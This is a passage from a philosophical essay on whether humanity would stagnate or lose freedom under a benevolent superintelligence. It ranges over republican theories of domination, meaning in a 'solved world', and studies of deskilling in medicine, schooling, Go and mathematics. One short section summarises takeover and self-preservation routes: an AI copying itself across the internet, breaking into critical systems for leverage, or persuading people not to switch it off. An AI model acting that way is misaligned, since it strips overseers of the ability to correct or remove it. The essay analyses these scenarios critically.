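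The last two are utopias without a single ruler. In the "libertarian utopia", superintelligent AIs, enhanced humans, uploads and ordinary people respect one another's property. The AIs are vastly richer, and people with land can sell them a little of it for a permanent income. Some zones ban both advanced AI and enhancement. Tegmark doubts that this arrangement would last. Kurzweil suggested that AIs would spare humans out of respect for their creators, but Tegmark replied that people owe their existence to their genes and still use birth control.

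The "egalitarian utopia", which comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, has no superintelligence. Robots make everything people need, everyone receives an income, and nobody owns ideas. People no longer have to work for a living, yet they invent more than before because they have time to. This society might not last, since continued progress could eventually produce a superintelligence.

### Which cases are stagnation

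| Case | Obsolescence | Subordination | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines | No | Yes, unseen | No, unless the Machines choose it |
| Pets | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The Culture | Almost complete | In practice | Only for some people |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes, openly | Yes for shared projects, though individuals can learn |
| Protector god | Not as far as people can tell | Yes, unseen | No, but progress may be slow |
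| Gatekeeper | Partly | On one question | In technology, beyond a certain point |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, for unenhanced people | In practice, if the AIs stop respecting property | Possibly in the human-only zones |
| Egalitarian utopia | In routine work | No | No |

Humanity clearly stagnates under the humanoids and the zookeeper. It also stagnates under the benevolent dictator, because humanity as a whole no longer discovers or decides anything, even if a particular person learns a good deal of physics. The zookeeper, at least in its main version, lacks goodwill. That leaves the humanoids and the dictator as cases of stagnation under a benevolent AI, and the humanoids qualify only if guarding people from every risk counts as wishing them well. Wozniak's robots would probably qualify too, though he said too little about life as a pet to be sure.

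Subordination is much more common in these stories than stagnation. Someone who dislikes every future with a ruling AI may therefore object mainly to being ruled, even if they describe the problem as boredom or decline. The two problems need different remedies. The dictator could make human discovery worthwhile again by hiding itself and its answers, and its subjects might be much happier. But it would then be a protector god with as much power over them as before.

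## Freedom under a benevolent superintelligence

The subjects of a benevolent dictator are subordinate even if the dictator never mistreats them. Whether that alone wrongs them depends partly on what freedom is. The usual modern view is that people are free when nobody interferes with their choices. Republican philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) think people are free only when nobody *could* interfere at will. If a kind superintelligence left people alone, they would be free on the usual view but not on the republican one, because it could still interfere whenever it chose.

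### The horse and its rider

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to revive the republican view, which he traces to ancient Rome. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans thought a slave was unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed, because the slave still depended on the master's will. Pettit calls this dependence domination. One agent dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if it never does.

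Pettit uses "interference" to mean removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. The employer has not interfered with her, but Pettit would say that she has latitude without liberty, because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

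Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband denies her nothing but has tremendous power over her, according to the account of Pettit's argument in Prospect. Pettit compares people in her position to a horse that its rider has given free rein. The horse may go where it likes, but the rider can take up the reins again at any moment, as Shand (2014) describes the image in a review of Pettit's book *Just Freedom*.

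If freedom is only the absence of interference, the horse and Nora are free for as long as the rider and the husband stay indulgent. Pettit told Persuasion that this view first appears clearly in Jeremy Bentham's work, and Isaiah Berlin defended it most famously in 1958. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's objection that freedom requires open doors and also "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door".

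Republicans object to power only when it is arbitrary, which in Pettit's sense means unchecked, so even a wise and fair ruler's power can be arbitrary. A tax office interferes with people's choices, but it does not dominate them if they control the law it enforces. Freedom does not require perfect protection from arbitrary power. By Pettit's "eyeball test", protection is sufficient if people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

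### Sparrow's argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this theory to Minsky's remark about keeping people as pets. The argument of Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, can be set out in six steps:

1. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not it wants to.
3. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices.
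4. People could not effectively contest its decisions or remove it, so its power would be arbitrary.
5. Making it friendly would change what it wants to do but not what it can do.
6. So people under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree, however well it treated them.

The first two steps come from Pettit, and few people who take superintelligence seriously would dispute the third. The fifth is Sparrow's main point, which he sums up as "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

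Step 4 is more open to challenge, because it depends on engineering and politics as well as philosophy. Sparrow takes it from earlier writers on superintelligence and says it is "an article of faith" for them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives some reasons to believe it. A superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it switched on. The paper compares people trying to control a superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult.

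These reasons apply to an AI that is determined to stay in power. A friendly one might step aside if people asked, but on Sparrow's view it would still be their ruler, because they could remove it only with its consent.

One proposal is that the AI should only carry out what people decide, like a very capable civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The government must listen to people and justify itself to them, and they must be able to stop it if they remain unconvinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Suppose people vote against a dam the AI has proposed, and the AI drops the plan. If it could have built the dam anyway, people got their way only because it let them.

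People would also fail the eyeball test. Sparrow doubts that looking into a superintelligence's security cameras would reassure people that it saw them as equals. He expects them to pander to it as cats and dogs do to their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it will respond.

This is doubtful as a prediction about feelings. People whose families had lived under a kind AI for five generations might not fear it. But Pettit's test is whether they have good reason for fear or deference, so contented people can fail it too. He also thinks someone can be unfree without knowing it and find out only years later. On this view, Asimov's Machines dominate everybody, including the many people who think humans are still in charge.

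Sparrow concludes that worrying about how to make AI friendly is "a distraction", and that people who think their research might lead to superintelligence should reconsider whether to do it. The first claim goes too far, because even if people are unfree under both a kind master and a cruel one, it matters enormously which one they have.

### Would the same argument count against God?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replied that Sparrow's premises would also give people a reason to want God not to exist. By "God", Luck means a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as a friendly superintelligence. This God must be able to intervene in the world but might never do so. Anyone who hopes that such a being exists, as even an atheist can, must therefore reject one of the premises or find a relevant difference between God and the AI.

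Luck looks for a difference in each of Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people:

- **Goodness:** A perfectly good God would interfere only for good reasons. But Sparrow has already said that a dictator who acts only in people's interests is still a dictator.
- **Consultation:** God might ask people what they want before, say, flooding the world. But people could not overthrow God if they disliked the decision.
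- **Limits on desire:** Sparrow doubts that an AI unable to want certain things would be a genuine agent. But a perfectly good God cannot have immoral desires, and believers still regard God as an agent. Most people are likewise unable to want to torture a child for fun.
- **Equality:** Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal, so people fail the eyeball test here as well.

Luck concludes that none of the four separates the two cases.

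The point about goodness depends on Pettit's objection to paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In a passage Luck quotes, Pettit says a paternalist follows his own interpretation of your interests and treats yours as inferior, and he calls this "an exemplar of domination". Suppose a doctor secretly replaces a patient's cigarettes with harmless ones. The patient may live longer, but the doctor has taken over a decision that belonged to the patient. A superintelligence would judge people's interests much better than any doctor, but for Pettit its interference would still be wrong because the people affected would have no control over the decision.

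Luck also found a passage from 1997 in which Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a state without domination. Luck concedes that the passage may be only rhetorical, but it suggests a problem for Sparrow. People already dominate one another, and a benevolent AI could stop much of that by protecting Nora from her husband and the worker from her employer. Someone who wanted as little domination as possible might accept one kind master to be rid of thousands of unreliable ones. But the AI's power would reach into every part of life, and people could not leave it as they can sometimes leave a husband or a job.

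The comparison with God gives people who are happy for God not to exist no reason to change their minds. Those who do want God to exist can also point out that God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and everyone else would have to trust that they had succeeded. This difference makes the AI much riskier, but it does not support Sparrow's claim that power dominates even when there is no risk of its misuse.

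Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, replied directly to Luck. They consider his approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. Koutsakis and Giannakaki seem right about the second case, because people who don't understand the superintelligence could not tell a good ruler from a convincing imitation.

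### Whether the loss of freedom is bad

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would make people less free, but he rejects the premise that people should want unlimited freedom. He imagines two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though people are less free in it.

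He therefore recommends "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as people can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons. Such a ruler would weigh the wrong it could prevent against the freedom it would take away by stepping in. It would leave alone a parent who scolded a child slightly too harshly but stop one who burned the child with a cigarette.

Parents are also Luck's everyday example of acceptable domination. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that taking away all of parents' power over their children would deprive the children of good care and intimacy. She says parents should dominate their children as little as they can.

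The alien example is a persuasive argument for having an AI prevent atrocities. It also shows why the AI's power might have to be beyond human control, since people bent on war would switch off any AI they could. But protecting aliens from people is not paternalism, so the example supports something like Tegmark's gatekeeper, with a wider list of forbidden acts, much better than an AI that manages people's lives for their own good. The example of parents does concern people's own good, but parents have power over children because children cannot yet judge for themselves, and that power normally ends when they grow up. Luck acknowledges that adults are different and does not argue that people are like children beside a superintelligence.

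So Luck gives good reason to think that some domination is worth accepting, though what people lose by it could still be great. Sparrow can accept much of this. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he says they should see the prospect as "threat rather than promise". The two disagree more about how much freedom is worth than about whether people would lose it.

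### What else people lose with power

People could lose more than freedom from domination. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), Bales distinguishes power over others from the power to do things. Someone can gain the power to do things without taking anything from anyone. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes richer and more able to act, and so do the patients. Even power over others doesn't always disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit.

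Bales describes three ways AI could disempower people. He assumes that the AI systems don't care about human flourishing, so the last column below extends his terms to the case where a benevolent AI is in charge.

| Loss | What it involves | Under a benevolent AI in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Others hold illegitimate power over people | Yes, if power that people cannot check is illegitimate even in kind hands |
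| Incapacitation | People cannot build good lives, with food, shelter, friendships and meaning | Probably not as regards food and shelter, but perhaps as regards meaning |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity has no influence over the shape of civilisation | Yes, unless the AI carries out people's decisions |

People can be disenfranchised even if they keep control of their own surroundings. Bales imagines humans running a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People might live exactly as they wished but have no say in nearly everything that happened afterwards. Someone who objects to this is complaining mainly about having no say, rather than about having a master, so Sparrow's argument covers only part of what people may dislike about losing power.

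Bales mostly leaves open whether these losses are bad, and takes no side on Pettit or Sparrow. He points out that the answer may change over time. If a society of humans and far more numerous AIs already existed, and the AIs had moral status, it might be fair for the AIs to have most of the influence. That would not mean people should create such a society.

### Three kinds of benevolent AI

Sparrow thinks that a guarantee of an AI's good behaviour is not enough to keep people free, because the AI could still harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that people could keep their freedom if the AI's design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

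That warning matters even if the design works. An AI that could never want to harm a mountaineer might still take away her ropes because it believed this was good for her. Williamson's humanoids likewise took over people's lives to guard them from harm. An inability to want harm therefore protects people from malice but not from paternalism. To protect their freedom as Pettit understands it, the AI would also have to be unable to override people's own view of their interests.

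Suppose instead that people can switch the AI off by a majority vote. On paper this meets Sparrow's demand that people be able to overthrow their rulers. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to override an AI is not enough if people can't use it in practice. Central banks can be independent partly because legislators can change their mandates, and occasionally do. Minsky's point about dependence applies too, since voters might rely on the AI too heavily to switch it off. If they also got their news from the AI, they might never learn of a reason to switch it off.

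The same paper says republicans usually deal with domination by reforming institutions, for example by narrowing an official's mandate or replacing the official. Such reforms do little good when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. The paper concludes that applying Pettit's theory to superintelligence will probably require new theoretical work.

A switch that worked would make a big difference, though it would not free everyone. If 60% of voters liked how the AI treated the other 40%, the minority could not remove it. Pettit's republic also needs ways for individuals and small groups to challenge decisions, such as courts that the AI must obey.

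Suppose that 70% of voters put the AI in charge after a long and honest debate, and that nobody can remove it afterwards. The voters consented, as the basketball players did, but a player who changes her mind can quit. If Nora had married freely in a country without divorce, her husband would have just as much power over her. Eighty years after the vote, hardly anyone alive would have taken part in it. The vote might make the AI's rule more legitimate at the start, but it would give later generations no control.

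Luck's view gives quite different answers, because for him all three cases depend on whether the AI would interfere only when that was right. An AI might meet this standard even if nobody had chosen it and nobody could remove it. One that obeyed every vote might fall short, since it could end up helping with an atrocity.

### Whether unused power wrongs anyone

The two sides disagree about whether power that nobody uses wrongs the people under it, and they could agree on all the facts of these cases without settling that question. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book criticises republicans, thinks they worry about "some counterfactual world" in which the powerful behave badly, when they should worry about this one. He also argues that if the mere possibility of bad behaviour were enough for domination, everyone would always be dominated, since any group might band together against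 someone.

Pettit replies that such a group has no power over anyone until it forms and knows what it can do, whereas a master already has that power. The master's subjects therefore have reason to be concerned about the probability that the master will interfere and, separately, about the master's power to do so, which remains a concern however small the probability becomes.

Pettit answers the point about groups well. A superintelligence in charge would already exist and know its own strength, so it would count as a master. But Pettit doesn't show how much the power itself matters when the chance of its misuse is close to zero. Cases involving people are little help, because no rider, husband or employer is certain to stay kind. Much of what seems wrong in Nora's marriage may be the risk that her husband will misuse his power.

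People would probably still have some complaint against a benevolent superintelligence even if it posed no danger. Many people would be angry to learn that a neighbour had held a key to their house for twenty years, even if the neighbour had never used it and never would have. It is much less clear that this complaint outweighs an end to poverty and disease.

Under Kolodny's own theory, people would have a weaker complaint against an AI. He thinks the deeper wrong is being placed below another person in a social hierarchy, and that only natural persons can have that relation to each other. A superintelligence is not a natural person, so it could have power over people without making them inferior in his sense.

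Sparrow thinks even the best result of building a superintelligence is bad. Luck illustrates what this implies by comparing the decision to boarding a plane. People normally board despite a small chance of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without working out the odds of a crash. Luck thinks the best result of building a superintelligence might be acceptable, so he does need to consider the odds of disaster, and he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

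Both views could support waiting to build a superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it reliably good. If engineers solved that problem, Luck would have much less reason to object, but Sparrow would still object to any superintelligence that people could not control. Luck notes, however, that the comparison with the plane assumes the other options are no worse. If refusing to build a friendly superintelligence meant that somebody else would build a hostile one, even a convinced republican might choose the friendly one.

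## Skill and purpose when machines do everything better

People might still learn Greek at seventy or become very good cooks even if nobody needed them and they could not remove the superintelligence that governed them. Sparrow and Luck disagree about how much that loss of freedom matters, but neither argument shows that people would stop developing. Whether they would stop depends more on motive. People learn many things because somebody, often an employer, needs the result, and a superintelligence that took over their jobs would also remove that reason to learn.

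Individuals and civilisations can stagnate or advance independently of each other. Someone who takes up the violin at sixty may develop a great deal without adding anything to music, and machines might cure a hundred diseases in a year when no human learned anything new. People's collective understanding is separate from both, since it grows only if enough of them master difficult subjects and teach them to others. It could shrink while machines' knowledge grew and people's hobbies flourished.

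One case is useful for comparing the main philosophical positions. A woman wants to climb a mountain, although a machine would carry her to the summit in ten minutes, safely and for free. People already make a similar choice on Snowdon, the highest mountain in Wales, where hundreds of thousands walk up every year even though a railway has taken passengers up since 1896. But those walkers go home to work that other people need them to do, which they might not have if machines did everything better.

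### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people in older utopias, which Bostrom calls shallow, still have problems but handle them better, for instance by sharing scarce goods fairly. In Bostrom's "solved world", human effort has no practical use, a condition he calls "post-instrumental".

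Bostrom describes two stages of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all the jobs, and people fill their time with leisure. He thinks they could adapt to this fairly well if schools taught children how to live instead of how to earn. Retired people already manage without jobs, and many enjoy it.

Deep redundancy goes further, because it also removes the practical reasons behind leisure. A treatment could keep people fit without exercise, and a machine might one day write knowledge into their brains so that they needn't study. Even choosing a sofa becomes pointless once an AI can predict which one the buyer will like best.

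If the climber used to be a mountain guide, she loses that job under shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy also removes her other practical reasons to climb. She no longer needs to climb to keep her heart healthy or to see the view, and she could have vivid memories of the ascent without making it. Bostrom offers five things that might still make her life worth living.

| What remains | Meaning | For the climber |
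|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Feeling good, which technology could guarantee | She is happy on the mountain, but could be as happy at home |
| Texture of experience | Attention to things worth noticing, such as beauty | She sees the dawn on the ice and knows what she is looking at |
| Activity for its own sake | Doing something without needing a further result | She likes moving over rock |
| Artificial purpose | A goal that people adopt in order to have one | She vows to reach the top unaided before she turns fifty |
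| Ties to other people and to tradition | Wishes and customs that only a particular person can fulfil | Her daughter wants to climb her grandfather's route with her mother |

The last row seems the strongest. The daughter wants her mother's company, and a better climber could not take her mother's place. Bostrom's point applies to much more than climbing, because people often care who does a thing as well as whether it gets done.

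An artificial purpose is more fragile. Halfway up, cold and frightened, the climber can release herself from her vow and call the machine. She could prevent this by asking her friends to hold her to the vow, or by taking a drug that made her want the summit badly enough. But Bostrom also assumes that human nature has become fully malleable. If she can choose her desires, she could also choose to be content in an armchair, and it is hard to say why wanting the summit would be better.

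Some readers found his answers too tentative. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes one complaint that the book surveys every possible answer and then runs out of time on page 427. The writer Calum Chace doubts the premise, because in the past every solved problem has revealed several new ones. New problems may well keep appearing, but people would still be redundant if machines were also better at solving those.

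### Games as worthwhile obstacles

The philosopher of sport Bernard Suits imagined a similar world decades earlier in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable. In his utopia, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) describes it, machines read people's minds, and anyone who needs a house only has to think of one. The Grasshopper concludes that people there would have nothing to do except play games, and that this is the ideal of human existence.

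Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts. The player has a goal that makes sense apart from the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The rules still allow less efficient ways, such as hitting the ball with a club. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

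The climber fits this definition closely. She wants to stand on the summit, but her rule forbids using the machine, and she accepts the rule because there would be no climb without it. The machine makes a once necessary obstacle unnecessary, but it does not change the rock or her muscles, and for Suits it takes nothing away from the climb.

He was less sure that people would accept this. Two of his utopians, Striver and Seeker, are bored with having everything. Striver takes up carpentry, though machines could supply any house, and Seeker works on scientific problems whose answers are already in the computers. At the end of the book the Grasshopper has a vision in which people like them learn that they are only playing games, and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better and that the old scientific problems need solving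 again, and eventually they ban the computers.

So Suits noticed the main weakness of his own proposal, which is that games can supply difficulty, skill and company, but some people also need to believe that the result matters. The climber may be one of them, and she will find no consolation in Suits's definition if she would feel foolish on reaching the top and finding a café full of people who came up by machine.

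In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks such work makes many people miserable. But he worries that in the rest of life, machines can monopolise attention, manipulate people, and leave them in a kind of "techno-superstition", in which they depend on devices they do not understand. Above all, he worries that machines can turn people into "moral patients", who passively receive well-being and no longer bring about change themselves. A woman whom a machine lifts to a summit, for example, gets the view without doing anything to reach it.

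Danaher considers two remedies. People could become cyborgs and keep a useful role by improving themselves, but they would face the difficulties of keeping pace with machines. He finds more promise in what he calls a virtual utopia, a life built around activities whose stakes people largely create for themselves, with or without headsets. A football league, for example, matters to its supporters because they have agreed to care about it. Danaher argues that much of what people call reality is already virtual in this sense.

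On this view the climb is a real achievement, because it is difficult and the climber reaches the top by her own ability. She can also become braver and more patient on the way. This is a good answer to the fear that individuals would stagnate. It does much less to answer the fear that civilisation would, since a society could play excellent games for ten thousand years while its machines made every discovery.

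### Having something of consequence to do

Yudkowsky addressed the problem in a series of essays on what he called "fun theory", published in December 2008 and January 2009. One of them, *High Challenge*, starts from the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work, so people will play computer games. Games also take effort, so other programs will help with the difficult parts, until people sit forever in front of a screen showing that they have won. Nobody wants this, which suggests that people value playing more than winning. One commenter on the essay, who described himself as fairly wealthy and quite fit, had spent just over 1,000 hours on World of Warcraft in the previous three years.

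So far Yudkowsky and Suits agree, but they disagree about Banks's Culture novels. Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* is about people's control of their own lives, while his *Amputation of Destiny* is about their importance in the world. *Amputation of Destiny* opens with a passage from *Consider Phlebas*. According to the passage, the Culture could satisfy every desire of its citizens from within except "the urge not to feel useless", which it deals with by doing good works among less fortunate civilisations.

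Yudkowsky objects that the Minds are also far better than humans at the good works, which leaves humans nothing of consequence to do. Banks's people are free and long-lived, but they are no longer the main characters in their own history. Yudkowsky preferred to avoid creating beings like the Minds, at least at first. He thought a superintelligence might be a powerful process that is not a person. People would then not have to be overshadowed by somebody greater, and could grow more intelligent at their own pace.

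The mountain example shows what he was worried about. Suppose a storm traps two other climbers near the summit. In the past, the woman might have saved their lives with skills she had learned on easier days. Now the machine reaches them in four minutes. Suits can restore the climb by adding a rule, but he can't restore the rescue, because somebody would have to hold the machine back while two people froze, and no decent society would do that to preserve her sense of purpose.

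This loss is real, and games cannot make up for it. Its size depends on how much of a good life consists of such moments. Most climbers never rescue anyone, and most people's work has little effect on history. Most people matter mainly to a few dozen others, and Bostrom's daughter-and-mother cases would still apply. A surgeon, an engineer or a campaigner would lose more. Being a Mind might not be much better either, since even the Minds have few important things left to do in a civilisation that has solved nearly all its problems.

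*Free to Optimize* adds a worry about help that people do not notice. An AI could improve somebody's life by constantly arranging lucky chances, but the person would then no longer be directing that life. Yudkowsky favoured changing the general conditions and letting people act within them. On the mountain, that would mean providing a net to catch anyone who falls, rather than a machine that quietly moves each handhold to where the climber is reaching. He mentioned a claim, from a book on the evolution of morality, that animals prefer rewarding themselves to being rewarded by a caretaker, but said he could not trace the result and that it might be bogus. The preference is plausible in people, but the animal claim is poor evidence for it.

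### What people lose when a machine helps

The philosophers mostly assume that people could keep their skills if they wanted to. Doctors are a useful test of this because they have strong reasons to stay good at their work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived and in the three months after.

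The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, according to The Decoder. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the central figure is right, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand than before.

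The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain part of the fall. For example, the centres went from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The study also covered only one AI system.

However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" that doctors who use such systems can go on learning. The Polish result is a warning that experienced people can get worse within months, but it does not show that they generally do.

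An experiment on students gives firmer evidence about cause and effect. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a version of the chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

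During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those without AI. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not seem to realise that they had learned less.

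The harm depended on how the machine was used, since a tutor that gave hints largely prevented it. But the tutor's large advantage during practice also disappeared in the exam. Similarly, a machine that hauls the climber over the hard pitches will get her higher that day but leave her weaker afterwards. One that only points out footholds might do no damage, though she should not mistake the height she reaches with it for her own ability.

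### Go and chess after the machines won

Go players have lived with superhuman machines for a decade. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, four games to one in March 2016, and its successors soon became far stronger than any human. If superior machines weakened people's will to improve, professional play should have got worse.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players over 71 years, comparing each with the move a strong Go program would have chosen. Professionals made markedly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties.

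Some of the gain could come from players memorising a program's usual openings. In *How does AI improve human decision-making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed 749,190 professional moves and found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, which fits this explanation. But they also found that players made fewer and smaller errors. Younger players gained more than older ones.

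Chess has a longer history of the same kind. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used the gradual spread of early chess computers to estimate their effect, and found that they helped players improve when they lacked good human opponents. The computers were an imperfect substitute, because people who trained with them did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes. People also kept playing chess after computers surpassed them. In December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members.

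Lee Sedol, by contrast, retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". We can learn little from an average about the people who most needed to be the best, and a society of obsolete people would include many who had built their lives on being unusually good at something.

The doctors and the Go players probably fared differently because of when the machine was present. The machine marked adenomas while the doctors were looking for them. Go players study a program's suggestions at home and then play tournaments without it, under rules that organisers enforce. The Turkish pupils fit this pattern too. People seem to keep their skills when they regularly have to perform without help, but this conclusion comes from comparing very different studies, and no single experiment has tested it across all three settings.

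Go and chess also had an advantage over most human activities because they were already games, and nobody needed them to produce food or cure illness. Their survival is good evidence for Suits's claim that unnecessary obstacles can hold people's interest, but it is weaker evidence about people who cared about the results of their work.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics falls between a game and a practical profession. People do it for its beauty and difficulty, but also to find out what is true, which until recently only they could do. In 2026 AI began to solve famous open problems. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that the best-known protest came a week after AI solved one of the biggest.

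In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration of protest by 25 winners of the Fields Medal. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will produce a flood of true-or-false verdicts without any of this. They also point out that supervisors often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, so an answer from a machine can defeat the purpose.

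The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 illustrates their distinction. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the Anthropic number theorist Levent Alpöge and the model Claude produced it in about six weeks, as some 17 million lines of computer code. A proof checker confirmed every line. Everyone then knew that the hypothesis was true, but nobody could follow why, and mathematicians at Waterloo and elsewhere started writing a version that people could read.

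Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, disputes the medallists' view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the meaning of "understanding" keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof took decades and thousands of pages, was already more than any one mathematician could absorb. Many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret what an AI produces, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a fault. His point about the history is fair, but this arrangement depends on people wanting to do the interpreting.

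The disagreement is partly about what mathematics is. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) describes colleagues who care above all about truth. By their reasoning, he says, society should divide its mathematical resources among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how much truth each can produce. Aougab answers that mathematics is by definition a human practice. If he is right, mathematics could die out even as machines prove theorems faster than ever.

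*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and 9% said more likely (Romero, 2026, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*). About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people said they would be "very unhappy" and six "very happy".

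Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* notes that participation was voluntary and that the sample does not represent the profession. Distressed people may have been more likely to answer. But they answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which may have added to their distress.

The survey does not distinguish between a lost sense of purpose and worse job prospects. Three-quarters of those who answered the question expected AI to make a permanent post harder to get. One respondent cited by DeepTech compared the $40,000 a year a university pays a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. If a benevolent AI supported everyone, this fear about employment would disappear, and some of the lost motivation might return.

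Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in "proof digestion", turning machines' proofs into surveys, new concepts and textbooks. More than half of the survey's respondents said they would leave if this were the only work left. Some doubted that anyone would pay for it, or expected AI to take it over as well. Yet understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty both came ahead of solving problems among their reasons for choosing mathematics.

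These answers look inconsistent, since the point of digestion is understanding. Another respondent's analogy may explain them. It compares a machine's proof to a sound bridge between two peaks. Anyone can walk across, but a person who has never been down in the valley won't know why the bridge is needed. On this view, people come to understand a problem largely by struggling with it, so a machine that removes the struggle also removes some of the understanding.

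Mathematicians could respond by treating their subject as a game in Suits's sense and agreeing to work without AI. One group that tried this told a visitor about a problem they had struggled with for months, and everyone agreed to work on it by traditional methods. A few days later the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete proof written by AI. A problem can be solved for the first time only once, so one person who breaks the agreement ends the contest for everybody, whereas a cheat in chess spoils only one game. Some respondents have stopped listing directions for future research in their papers, which protects the game but deprives the community of those ideas.

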